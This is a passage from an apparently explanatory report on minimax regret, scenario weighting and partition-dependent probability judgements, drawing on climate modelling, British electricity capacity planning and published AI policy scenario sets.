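Howard and Sterner's two estimates are a small example of the problem with "model democracy" in climate science. Suppose three research groups project 2, 3 and 4 degrees of warming, an average of 3. If the third group submits a second version of its model that also projects 4 degrees, the average rises to 3.25, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

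Some climate scientists reduce a model's weight when other models resemble it. A simple version gives each pair of models a similarity between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). Each model's weight is then proportional to

1 / (1 + the sum of its similarities to all the other models).

If the third group's two versions have a similarity of 1 and no other pair is similar, each version gets half the weight of any other model, and the average returns to 3. If their similarity is 0.5, each version gets two thirds of the weight of any other model, and the average is 3.1.

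Unlike the rule that deletes exact duplicates before averaging, similarity weights change gradually, so a one-point difference in a payoff has only a slight effect.

The analyst still has to choose what to compare. Two models might agree because they share code, which is a reason to count them as one, or because two teams independently got the right answer, which is a reason to trust them more. A formula that uses only the models' results treats both cases alike. Using the record of which models were developed from which would avoid this, but then someone has to judge how closely related two models are.

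Similarity weights also fail when a scenario splits into very different variants. Light preparation had a payoff of 120 in one form of the plateau and 40 in the other. Because these payoffs are so far apart, a formula based on them would give each form nearly a full weight, and the plateau would count almost twice. The two forms should share the plateau's old weight, however different they are, because they are parts of the same possibility.

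### The same test on an AI table

An AI analyst can run a small version of these experiments without any model. The next table shows one for the government's three options. The first row covers all 27 lists in which each scenario appears one, two or three times. Each of the other rows leaves out a different scenario.

| Change to the list | Equal-weight average selects | Minimax regret selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
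| Each scenario listed one to three times | Staged on 14 lists, light on 9, heavy on 2, heavy and staged tied on 2 | Staged on all 27 |
| Rapid progress removed | Light | Light |
| Gradual progress removed | Staged | Staged |
| Plateau removed | Heavy | Heavy |

Repeating scenarios changes the equal-weight choice on about half the lists and never changes the minimax-regret choice. But when a scenario is removed entirely, the two rules always make the same choice, and removing either extreme scenario changes that choice. The Lake Problem and the Tanzanian study varied which futures were covered, so they are closer to the last three rows than to the first.

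These tests take the payoffs as given. The Lake Problem is stylised, but its equations are explicit and many researchers have worked with them. Rennels and colleagues' climate models were calibrated to historical observations, although their damage estimates are much less certain. Nobody has comparable data on what heavy preparation would achieve if AI progress were rapid. An analyst of AI scenarios can test how much a recommendation depends on the list of scenarios, but changing the list won't reveal whether the 60 in the first cell of the table should have been 30.

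There is also no particular reason to expect the Lake Problem's stable rankings to carry over to AI policy. Scores in the Lake Problem were more consistent for economic utility, which changes smoothly with the inputs, than for phosphorus and reliability, which change abruptly when the lake passes its threshold. AI policy may also have thresholds, such as a point after which preparation comes too late.

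A computer model can score thousands of new scenarios by the same method. For AI scenarios, someone has to judge every payoff, so testing three options on 20 scenarios takes 60 judgements. Errors in those judgements alone could change the minimax-regret choice, as with the repeatedly scored plateau.

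## Minimax regret in British electricity planning

Since 2014, British electricity planners have used minimax regret, also called least worst regret, to decide how much generating capacity consumers pay for each winter.

### How much capacity to buy

In Britain's capacity market, the government pays power stations, batteries and other suppliers to be available in a particular winter. It holds a main auction about four years ahead and a smaller one a year ahead. The system operator, NESO (formerly part of National Grid), recommends a target for each auction in its yearly Electricity Capacity Report. An independent expert panel checks the analysis, and a minister sets the target.

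In the 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019–20, the cost of buying x megawatts (MW) of capacity in a given scenario was

£17,000 × expected unserved energy in megawatt-hours (MWh) + £49,000 × x.

Unserved energy is demand that the system can't meet. The first price is an estimate of what a lost MWh costs consumers, and the second is what a MW of new capacity costs for the winter.

The two prices imply a reliability standard. An extra MW costs £49,000 and saves one MWh in every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying as long as planners expect more than 49,000 / 17,000 = 2.9 hours of shortage. This is roughly the government's legal standard of three hours a year. Each scenario therefore has its own ideal capacity, the amount that brings the expected shortage down to about three hours.

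Buying more than that ideal adds at most £49 million of regret per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW). If planners buy too little, unserved energy grows roughly exponentially with the shortfall, and the regret soon becomes much larger.

### Two scenarios out of nineteen

The 2015 report used five main scenarios and 14 variants, such as a severe winter or low output from renewables. Anderson and Zachary reanalysed it and found that two of the variants, the most optimistic and the most pessimistic, determined the recommended capacity of 47.8 GW. The other 17 scenarios could change without affecting the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

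This is easy to see when planners choose a single quantity. At the minimax-regret capacity, some scenario's regret must rise if they buy less, and another's must rise if they buy more. Otherwise they could reduce the largest regret by changing how much they buy. One scenario of each kind is enough to determine this capacity.

Anderson and Zachary prove a general version. If a decision consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, then at most n + 1 of the listed scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret choice. A planner who chose both generating capacity and storage would need at most three. Each deciding scenario rules out improvement in some directions, and a theorem from geometry shows that n + 1 of them can always rule out every direction. The result has three conditions:

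- Any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed.
- In every scenario, a plan that lies between two others never has more regret than the worse of them.
- For every subset of the scenarios, exactly one plan has the smallest largest regret.

Yes-or-no projects break the first condition, because a planner can't build half a power line and get half the benefit. In Anderson and Zachary's counterexample, a planner can accept or reject each of three projects, so n + 1 is four, but the choice depends on all five scenarios. Minimax regret rejects every project when all five are included. Deleting any one scenario changes the choice, and each deletion leads to a different set of projects.

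However, a menu of m options never requires more than m scenarios. If we keep one scenario for each option, chosen so that the option's regret is largest there, and delete the rest, no option's largest regret changes, provided we still calculate regrets from the full menu. The government's three options for AI require only two scenarios, rapid progress and the plateau.

Minimax regret can also depend on how planners divide up the *decision*, such as whether they consider yes-or-no projects separately or together. Suppose building a line costs 3 in one scenario and nothing in another, while not building it costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. The largest regret is 3 if the line is built and 4 if it is not, so a planner using minimax regret builds it. Now suppose there are two such lines, whose costs add together. The largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both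 and 4 for building one, so a planner who considers them together builds only one. A planner who chooses the lowest equal-weight average cost builds both lines either way.

### Harmless duplicates, critical extremes

An invented example shows how the same fact protects the target from duplicates and exposes it to the choice of extremes. Suppose unserved energy halves with each extra GW, and three scenarios have ideal capacities of 40, 43 and 46 GW. With the 2015 prices, buying d GW more than a scenario's ideal (or less, if d is negative) gives a regret, in millions of pounds, of

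(49 / ln 2) × (2^(−d) − 1 + d × ln 2).

Let L be the lowest ideal capacity on the list and H the highest. Setting their regrets equal gives the minimax-regret target:

x = log₂[(2^H − 2^L) / ((H − L) × ln 2)].

For 40 and 46 GW, the formula gives 43.9 GW, with a regret of £126 million in each of the two scenarios. It uses no other ideal capacity. Equal-weight averaging instead gives the base-2 logarithm of the average of 2^(ideal capacity) over every entry on the list.

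| Ideal capacities on the list (GW) | Minimax regret selects | Equal-weight average selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 43, 46 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 40, 43, 46, 46 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 40, 43, 43, 43, 43, 46 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| 40, 45, 46 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 40, 43, 47 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| 39, 43, 46 | 43.7 | 44.6 |

The minimax-regret target does not change when the analyst repeats a scenario or moves the middle one. But making the most pessimistic scenario 1 GW worse raises the target by 0.8 GW, while making the most optimistic one 1 GW better lowers it by only 0.2 GW. The equal-weight average is just as sensitive to the most pessimistic scenario, because that scenario has by far the most unserved energy.

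The table also helps with a long-running disagreement over whether least worst regret assumes that all scenarios are equally probable. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015) described the method as a choice among equally probable cases, and the Panel of Technical Experts (2016) again wrote that it assumes equal probabilities. If it did, listing the 46 GW scenario twice would raise the target. The method treats scenarios equally only in the sense that any of them can set the largest regret.

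Official descriptions of regret can also be wrong. The Panel of Technical Experts (2017) defined it as the gap between an option's best and worst results across the scenarios. On that definition, an option that did equally badly in every scenario would have no regret.

### What the extreme cases added

The pessimistic extreme is often a "non-delivery" case, in which contracted suppliers fail to provide the capacity they promised. According to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the National Grid ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2021* (2021), a pessimistic non-delivery case and an optimistic over-delivery case determined the targets for both auctions. The one-year-ahead target was 4.5 GW, but would have been 4.1 GW without the two most extreme non-delivery cases. The four-years-ahead target was 44.1 GW, 2.8 GW above the operator's central forecast. The panel accepted both targets but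 worried about the cost of buying too much.

Whoever draws up the list therefore has a lot of influence, and the operator has its own interest in the result. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) notes that NESO would suffer some of the loss of reputation after a blackout but pays nothing for excess capacity. The panel has seen no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this position. Still, adding a pessimistic case is an easy way to be careful, and adding any number of moderate cases would not offset its effect.

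The target depends on the price put on unserved energy as well as on the scenario list. In 2015 the Panel of Technical Experts argued that £17,000 was too high a price to apply to every unserved MWh, because the operator can take cheaper emergency measures before cutting anyone off. The panel thought correcting this might lower the target by 0.9 GW or more, which is more than the two extreme cases added to the one-year-ahead target in 2021.

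### Why planners kept the rule

Planners use minimax regret partly because it is a clear procedure that doesn't need disputed probabilities. Anderson and Zachary note that public decisions can make or lose a lot of money for individual firms, so such a procedure helps planners avoid suspicions of favouritism. Regret also cancels out costs that the decision can't affect, such as the expense of a hydrogen network in one of the scenarios.

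National Grid argued that any probabilities would be arbitrary. In its response to the Panel of Technical Experts, it described an earlier analysis that included coal closures of up to 2.8 GW. National Grid rejected a suggestion to give these cases probabilities, and soon afterwards the closure of two coal stations was announced. It took this as proof that it had been right to refuse. This is weak evidence, because events with a probability of 20% happen quite often, so the closures would not show that a forecast of 20% was wrong.

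A better defence is that probabilities don't remove the need for judgement. The Panel of Technical Experts reported in 2017 that the statisticians Amy Wilson and Stan Zachary were critical of least worst regret but also saw major drawbacks in a fully probabilistic method. Analysts would need a probability for every combination of scenarios and variants, the calculation would be harder to follow, and the results would still be subjective, because they would depend on estimated probabilities instead of the choice of extreme scenarios.

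The point about effort and transparency is fair, but the two kinds of judgement have different effects. In a probabilistic analysis, someone who is unsure whether an extreme case belongs can give it a small probability, such as 2%. Under minimax regret, they must either include the case, which may then determine the target, or exclude it, so that it has no effect.

### Weighted regret

One compromise is to weight the regrets before taking the maximum, as in Dominitz and Manski's version of the rule. The Panel of Technical Experts tried this in 2016 on the analysis for the winter of 2020–21. They reduced the weights on the non-delivery cases in steps, with the worst case keeping the highest weight, and left every other case at 100%.

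| Weight on the worst non-delivery case | Target (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (and 100% on all the others) | 49.5 |
| 50% | 48.9 |
| 33% | 48.6 |
| 25% | 48.5 |
| 15% | 48.1 |
| Non-delivery cases removed | 48.1 |

National Grid had reported that the outcome would change only if a case were given a probability too low for the case to be credible. But in the panel's test, a weight of one half lowered the target by 0.6 GW. At £49,000 per MW, the full difference of 1.4 GW is worth about £69 million for one winter.

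These weights don't behave like probabilities when a scenario splits, although the panel called them probabilities. In the invented example, suppose an analyst lists the 46 GW scenario twice and gives each copy half the original weight. The scenario's largest weighted regret then falls by half, and the target drops from 43.9 to 43.5 GW. With ten copies at a tenth of the weight each, it drops to 42.4 GW. So an analyst who lists ten equally bad ways for power stations to fail, and divides the weight among them, would buy less protection against failure. To avoid this, every copy has to keep the full weight, as with the plateau scenario earlier.

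This makes weighted regret awkward for planners, who might reasonably describe a weight of 50% as "half as likely" and then find it natural to divide that weight when a scenario splits.

### The Edinburgh team's criticism

In February 2025, Dent and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reviewed the use of least worst regret in NESO's planning of the electricity transmission network. They wrote that the best decision depends crucially on which scenarios are on the list, so the objectivity that planners like in the method is "illusory". In their example, the capacity market, the method amounts to a weighted average of the ideal capacities in the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios, and planners might well choose those scenarios because the answer looks reasonable.

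They objected that the rule is menu-dependent and hard to extend to a series of decisions over time. They thought weighted regret was no real improvement, arguing that reducing the weight on an extreme case has no effect until the case suddenly drops out of the analysis. That claim seems too strong, because the target in the panel's 2016 test fell in several stages.

The main report published with the note, which Dent and colleagues produced with the consultancy Frazer-Nash, instead recommended *robust Bayesian analysis*, the approach described earlier in which planners assign probabilities and then vary them along with the scenarios and costs. It scored highest of the four methods compared, and least worst regret came second. The criteria gave the most weight to how easily planners could explain the results. Only seven people answered the survey that helped to set those weights, so the ranking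 is less informative than the arguments behind it.

In the invented example, suppose planners agree only that the 40 and 46 GW scenarios are equally likely and that each has a probability between 5% and 20%. The target with the lowest expected cost is between 43.4 and 44.2 GW, depending on the probability. The minimax-regret target is 43.9 GW, and its expected cost is never more than about £4 million above the lowest, so a robust Bayesian planner could accept it too. Real results have sometimes been similar. The Panel of Technical Experts described an earlier comparison by Zachary and Wilson in which a range of probabilities gave targets within about 0.4 GW of the least-worst-regret choice.

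Such agreement supports a particular target more than it does the minimax-regret rule. If planners later add a 50 GW scenario and give it a small enough probability, the expected cost of each target barely changes, but the minimax-regret target rises by several GW.

### A premium on top of the rule

The recommendation concerned network planning. The capacity auctions still use least worst regret, but NESO no longer relies on it alone. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) describes how NESO added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the result, giving a one-year-ahead target of 5.8 GW for winter 2026–27. The energy department, DESNZ (2026), later raised that target to 6.3 GW, citing technical considerations and expected non-delivery.

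NESO added 0.4 GW again in 2026, for a one-year-ahead target of 5.0 GW. Shanks (2026) accepted this in July in *Security of Electricity Supply*, a ministerial letter to NESO. At the 2015 price of capacity, the premium costs about £20 million a year.

The Panel of Technical Experts says a premium is needed because NESO changed its method. NESO now relies more on simulations that draw many possible outcomes around a central forecast, and compares fewer separate scenarios by least worst regret. It models non-delivery statistically, and its simulations include experts' uncertainty about structural changes in demand. The panel finds that the remaining scenarios are sparser, and that some of these, such as the weather cases, could also move into the simulations.

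This looks at least partly like merging, since a simulation that draws both high-demand and low-demand winters averages their unserved energy. Merging can lower an option's largest regret, so it could lead to less cautious choices than the old method did.

The invented example shows how this could lower the target. Suppose planners merge the three scenarios, with weights of 5% on 40 GW, 90% on 43 GW and 5% on 46 GW. The merged scenario has an ideal capacity of 43.4 GW, which is 0.5 GW below the old minimax-regret target, and buying that amount seems to involve no regret. If the 46 GW scenario then happened, the regret would be £234 million instead of £126 million. With equal weights on the three scenarios, however, merging would raise the target to 44.6 GW.

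Merging plausibly caused the real gap by lowering regret, but the panel's methodology section doesn't establish this. It gives no regrets for the same options before and after the change, and planners may have dropped some scenarios instead of averaging them. The panel also discusses a 90th-percentile estimate of peak demand, so part of the old range may still enter the analysis as a high case. NESO chose the 0.4 GW premium to keep reliability in line with earlier decisions, so it doesn't measure lost regret.

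The premium shows that officials had come to depend on more caution than the written standard required. Pessimistic cases in earlier scenario lists had supplied that caution, and when the lists became sparser, NESO had to add it back by hand. The panel wants the government to review the standard and to base future premiums on quantiles of the simulated risk, such as a shortage so large that planners expect a worse one in only one winter in ten. Splitting a scenario into duplicates would not change such a quantile if the duplicates' probabilities added up to the original probability.

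## Experiments on how people spread probability over a list

Before dividing a scenario's weight among its variants, an analyst has to give the scenario a weight, usually by asking people for probabilities. For example, the analyst might ask experts to spread 100% over rapid progress, gradual progress and a plateau. People tend to give each of n listed possibilities a probability too close to 1/n, so the experts' answers depend on how the list divides up the possible futures as well as on what they believe about AI. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*.

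### The hottest day of the week

Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated the effect in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. As Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) recount in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, some students at the University of Chicago judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. Their median answer was 30%. When the question was how likely the week's highest temperature was to occur on Sunday, the median was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't). The second suggests seven, and an equal split among them gives each day about 14%.

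Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collect the original figures. Fox and Rottenstreich put three such questions to 94 people. About 49% of answers to the second kind of wording matched 1/n, compared with 19% for the first kind. A further experiment with 42 people tested whether the second wording just lowers people's answers. Participants judged how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Counting days gives 5/7, or 71%, which is more than a half. This time the second wording produced higher answers, with a mean of 72% against 61%.

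Ding and Feldman repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. The effects were mostly smaller, as the median answers show.

| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title contested by seven teams | 20% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% |
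| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs offered to 100 applicants | 70% | 50% |

The difference for IBM was not statistically significant. The wording also did not affect a choice between a sure $10 and a bet on IBM that would pay $50. In a similar experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, however, 23% took the bet under one wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful.

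Wording is a rather weak way to change which possibilities people consider. A third of the participants who saw the first wording of the Sunday question still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the other six days themselves. A printed list of scenarios gives people less opportunity to divide up the possibilities on their own.

### The same range on two lists

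Fox and Clemen changed the list itself in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). In one of their studies, members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of academics and practitioners who study probability judgements professionally, judged the probabilities of different membership totals for the society in five years. Half of them saw five ranges with only the last above 1,000, while the others saw five ranges with four above 1,000. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% on the first list and 27% on the second.

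In another study, business students trained in probability judged where two stock indexes, the American NASDAQ and Jakarta's, would end the year. On one list, "4,000 or below" was one of four ranges, and on the other it was split into three of the four. Each student used the last digit of a phone number to decide which index went with which list, so it should have been obvious that the ranges contained no information about either index. The median probability that Jakarta's index would end at 4,000 or below was still 25% on the first list and 75% on the second, exactly what assigning 1/n to each range would give. For the NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

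The effect also persists when money is at stake. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) studied prediction markets in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. In these markets, people trade claims that pay out if an event happens, so a claim's price can be read as a probability. A summary of the same title from The Journalist's Resource describes a laboratory market with 192 traders. The researchers divided each outcome into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group and the highest two for the other. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, the first group priced claims on 20 to 23.9°C and on 24°C or more at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85, while the second group priced a single claim on 20°C or more at 0.707.

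A simple model makes these results comparable. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, mentions a proposal that a stated probability is a mixture of the person's belief and equal weights:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of the listed items).

The weight w measures how strongly the list pulls a person's answer toward 1/n, where n is the number of options listed. It is 0 for someone who reports their beliefs accurately and 1 for someone who answers 1/n whatever they believe. If two groups hold the same beliefs but see different lists, subtracting one group's answer from the other's cancels out the beliefs. Then w equals the observed gap divided by the gap we would see if everyone answered 1/n.

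| Who judged what | Observed gap, in points | Gap under pure 1/n | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision analysts, their society's membership | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Business students, NASDAQ | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Business students, Jakarta index | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Traders, weather | 14.9 | 33.3 | 45% |
| Traders, sports | 22.9 | 33.3 | 69% |
| Traders, finance | 26.7 | 33.3 | 80% |

These estimates are rough because some use medians and the market rows assume that the prices on each list add up to one, but even the smallest is far from zero.

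Sonnemann and colleagues also ran a game lasting several weeks, in which 456 players bet on basketball and football results. The median total for two separate ranges was 20 points higher than the median for the combined range in basketball, and 15 points higher in football. Their other two datasets came from existing markets. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one covered 153 markets on economic statistics run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, and the other covered 6.3 million racehorse starts. Prices in the bank markets were biased towards equal probabilities, and bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses, where 1/n is larger. This evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence because nobody randomly assigned traders to different lists.

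### Separate rows or a longer description

One explanation is that people judge a possibility more likely once something has brought it to mind. Caltech quotes Camerer: "Whatever we're thinking about, seems more likely." This was also the usual explanation for an older finding by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who in 1978 asked people why a car might fail to start. When they removed causes such as a dead battery from the list, the probability of those causes should have moved to the category "all other causes". Only some of it did, and the rest went to the causes still listed.

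Fox and Clemen tested this explanation with a question about which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the description of "a school other than Wharton" did not raise the probability people gave to that outcome, but giving each of those schools a separate branch did. So being reminded of the possibilities can't fully explain the effect, and the number of branches itself seems to matter. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each of the n branches a probability of 1/n and then adjust too little.

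A scenario analyst may want experts to remember that a plateau could come from a chip shortage or from exhausted research methods. Describing both causes under a single heading should distort the probabilities less than giving each its own row. Judging by the car experiment, experts will probably assign too little probability to the catch-all scenario "something else".

### How much knowledge helps

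The pull was half as strong for the NASDAQ as for Jakarta's index. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' median rating of their own knowledge was 7 for the NASDAQ and 0 for Jakarta. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a more controlled test, in which people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared. More repetitions and slower presentation made the effect significantly smaller but didn't remove it. One explanation, from *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, is that people combine a neutral starting assumption with whatever examples they can recall, so the assumption has more influence when they recall fewer examples.

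Expertise in a subject doesn't always prevent partition dependence. Suleymanov lists studies that found it among lawyers, doctors, car mechanics and professional forecasters. Options traders made choices consistent with expected utility when they knew the probabilities, but when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, their choices depended on how the possibilities were listed.

The effect can appear even when the correct probabilities can be calculated. Suleymanov reanalyses an experiment in which 308 Berkeley students estimated the probabilities of different numbers of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. One list had three items: four heads or fewer, exactly five, and six or more. The correct probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%, but on average the students gave almost exactly a third to each.

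AI experts know much more about their field than the students knew about Jakarta's stock market. But decision analysts can check old forecasts of membership figures against what happened, while AI experts have no past arrivals of advanced AI to check their forecasts against. The pull on AI experts is therefore unlikely to be much below the 25% found for decision analysts.

### What this does to the government's average

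Suppose an official believes that rapid progress, gradual progress and a plateau are equally likely. Given a list of these three scenarios, she assigns each a probability of a third, however strongly she is pulled toward 1/n, and staged preparation has the highest expected payoff. The analyst then splits the plateau into two kinds with identical payoffs and asks her again. Her beliefs haven't changed, but the list now has four scenarios, so 1/n is a quarter.

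| Pull | Total probability she gives the plateaus | Light preparation | Staged preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 33% | 46.7 | 50 |
| 25% | 38% | 48.8 | 50 |
| 40% | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 42% | 50.8 | 50 |
| 100% | 50% | 55 | 50 |

The last row shows equal-weight averaging. Any pull above 40% gives the same recommendation as equal weights, even though every number in the calculation came from the official and her probabilities add up to 100%. With the decision analysts' pull of 25%, listing three kinds of plateau produces a tie, and listing four puts light preparation ahead.

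The analyst can prevent this by keeping her first answer for the plateau and asking only how it divides between the two kinds. But her first answer also came from a list. If she had begun by asking whether progress would continue or stop, a pull of 50% would have put the plateau at 42%, and light preparation would have ranked first from the start. Averaging the answers of a large panel doesn't help, because everyone sees the same list.

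People with strong opinions are less affected. With a pull of 50%, the official who gives rapid progress 80% would say 57%, and the one who gives it 10% would say 22%. The first would still prepare heavily and the second lightly. But their answers would be only half as far apart as their real views, so a survey could make experts look closer to consensus than they are.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so it avoids bias in how people assign them, but a similar bias can affect the payoffs. Analysts often build a payoff from several weighted criteria. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that business students in a 1988 study gave "job security" a weight of 0.30 when rating jobs, while another group, who saw it split into the firm's stability and personal job security, gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44. If officials weigh "safety" against two or three separately listed economic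 benefits, the way the criteria are divided can affect every regret in the table.

### Asking with more than one list

If different lists produce different answers, an analyst can use the difference to estimate what people believe. The decision analysts' answers of 12% and 27% imply a pull of 25%. Putting this into the formula gives 12% = 0.75 × belief + 0.25 × 20%, so the belief is about 9%, lower than both stated answers.

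This correction works only if the answers reflect some belief. The answers about Jakarta's index imply a pull of 100%, so any belief would fit them. Two lists also can't test the formula, because calculating its two unknowns takes both answers.

For the coin experiment, Suleymanov uses a slightly different formula, in which each stated probability is proportional to the belief raised to a power λ. A λ of 1 means accurate reporting, 0 means equal weights, and anything above 1 means exaggerating the differences. If beliefs match the true probabilities, the best-fitting λ is 0.82 for a list of all eleven possible results, 0.70 for yes-or-no questions about single results, and 0.05 for the list of three. It is 2.17 for a list of five, so the students exaggerated how likely five heads was on that list. An analyst who measured the pull toward equal weights on one list and used it to correct another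 could therefore make the answers worse.

Suleymanov solves this by assuming a constant λ only across the yes-or-no questions, which ask about each result separately. Since the underlying beliefs must add up to 100%, the answers determine both λ and the beliefs. The recovered beliefs then fitted the students' answers on the other lists better than the true probabilities did, and for the list of eleven the typical error fell from 3.1 to 1.4 points. This is encouraging, although each of the other lists still needed its own λ. For AI scenarios, the same method would mean asking experts separately about rapid progress, gradual progress and a plateau before showing them any list.

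Asking the same person about several lists can introduce a second bias, in which answers to earlier questions influence later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) model this bias in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. For example, an expert who has just said 30% for a plateau may repeat that number to be consistent. Giving different lists to randomly chosen groups avoids this, but it shows only the average effect of the list, not its effect on any one expert.

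Asking for a range instead of a single number is less promising. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people who gave a lower and an upper probability still showed partition dependence. This affects the robust Bayesian analysis that Dent and colleagues recommend to electricity planners. If the planners' ranges come from one list of scenarios, every probability in them may be biased towards 1/n, and a recommendation that holds across the whole range could still depend on the list.

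### Reading a survey of AI scenarios

In a hypothetical survey, AI experts give slow, moderate and rapid progress average probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The closeness of these answers to a third each doesn't show partition dependence, because the experts may believe exactly what they said. If their answers were pulled halfway from their beliefs toward a third each, those beliefs would be about 27%, 47% and 27%.

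Answers far from 1/n don't rule out the effect either. The decision analysts said 12% where 1/n would have given 20%, and 27% where it would have given 80%. Neither answer looks like a default to 1/n, and we can see the pull toward 1/n only by comparing the two.

A survey can make that comparison by showing a random half of its experts a list with one scenario split in two. If the original list has three scenarios, the split scenario's total probability should rise by a sixth of the pull, which is about 8 points for a pull of 50% and 4 points for a pull of 25%. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, as many did in Ding and Feldman's study, the survey would need about 90 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference, and about 360 for the 4-point difference. Splitting the scenario into four would double the expected difference, so about 90 experts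 in each group would be enough for a pull of 25%.

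## How AI strategy reports divide the future

Governments and research organisations have published many lists of AI scenarios. They rarely assign weights to the scenarios or score policies against them. Anyone applying a decision rule therefore has to supply the numbers, and the result may depend on which list they start from.

### Four published scenario sets

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The scenarios form a grid based on whether one actor leads AGI development or several race for it, and on whether AGI strengthens the United States,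 strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and give no weights, payoffs or specific policy recommendations for them.

The list of scenarios changed during the study. Interviewees saw three headings: a renaissance under strict controls, a halt to development, and a failure of governance, which had three versions. Weighting the three headings equally gives failure a third of the weight, but weighting all five scenarios equally gives it three fifths.

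The second set comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran with the Privy Council Office for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers. This makes 30 combinations, from which they select five scenarios for 2030:

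- **Stall**: AI is only slightly more advanced than in 2026.
- **Precarious Precipice**: AI is very capable and mostly controllable, but short of AGI.
- **Hypercompetition**: two or more actors each control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.
- **Hyperpower**: one actor controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI**: there is at least one superintelligence that nobody can control.

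They selected the five scenarios to draw attention to neglected security risks, and they give no probabilities or payoffs. They consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely if it arrives soon, but include it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Two of the five scenarios assume such control, so equal weights would give it a total weight of 40%.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) draws on experts and evidence about AI capabilities to set out four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD judges all four plausible, which doesn't mean they are equally likely. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has five scenarios, which range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". It includes charts that rate scenarios on six scales, such as security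 and job displacement. These ratings describe how good or bad each future would be, but a government can't choose which future occurs. To use either decision rule, it would need to know how well each policy performs in each future.

The next table shows the weight slow or halted progress would have in three of these lists if every entry were equally likely.

| List | Entries with slow or halted progress | Equal weight |
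| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's eight scenarios | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| CIGI's five rates of progress | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| CIGI's five selected scenarios | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| OECD's four classes | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The lists serve different purposes, and RAND assumes in its list that AGI is possible, so they are only loosely comparable. But the weight doubles between two lists in the same CIGI report without any new information about AI.

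### Why researchers merge scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain their selections, so readers can check them against the test for duplicates. They merge the case of one rogue superintelligence with the case of several because the implications for humanity are similar enough. That justifies the merge as long as every policy does equally well in both cases.

They also treat a plateau and continued fast progress as roughly interchangeable, but for a different reason. During a plateau, nobody could be confident that a breakthrough wasn't about to end it. That is a good reason to prepare for both, but it doesn't make them duplicates. Different policies can work best in two futures that look identical today, and showing such differences is the usual reason for making a payoff table.

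RAND's grid has the opposite problem, because it can separate futures that are alike for a particular decision. In one scenario a coalition of democracies leads, and in another the United States leads alone. Export controls on advanced chips help the American side in both, so the two scenarios may be near-duplicates for a decision about those controls. But they differ a great deal for a decision about whether the government should take direct control of AI development, because AI favours attackers in the second scenario but not in the first, where wide use is therefore fairly safe.

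### Nobody seems to have scored the options

As of December 2026, no AI strategy study appears to have published a full table of options and scenarios and applied minimax regret or an equal-weight average to it. Climate economists are well ahead, since Rennels and colleagues scored 100 policies in 100 scenarios.

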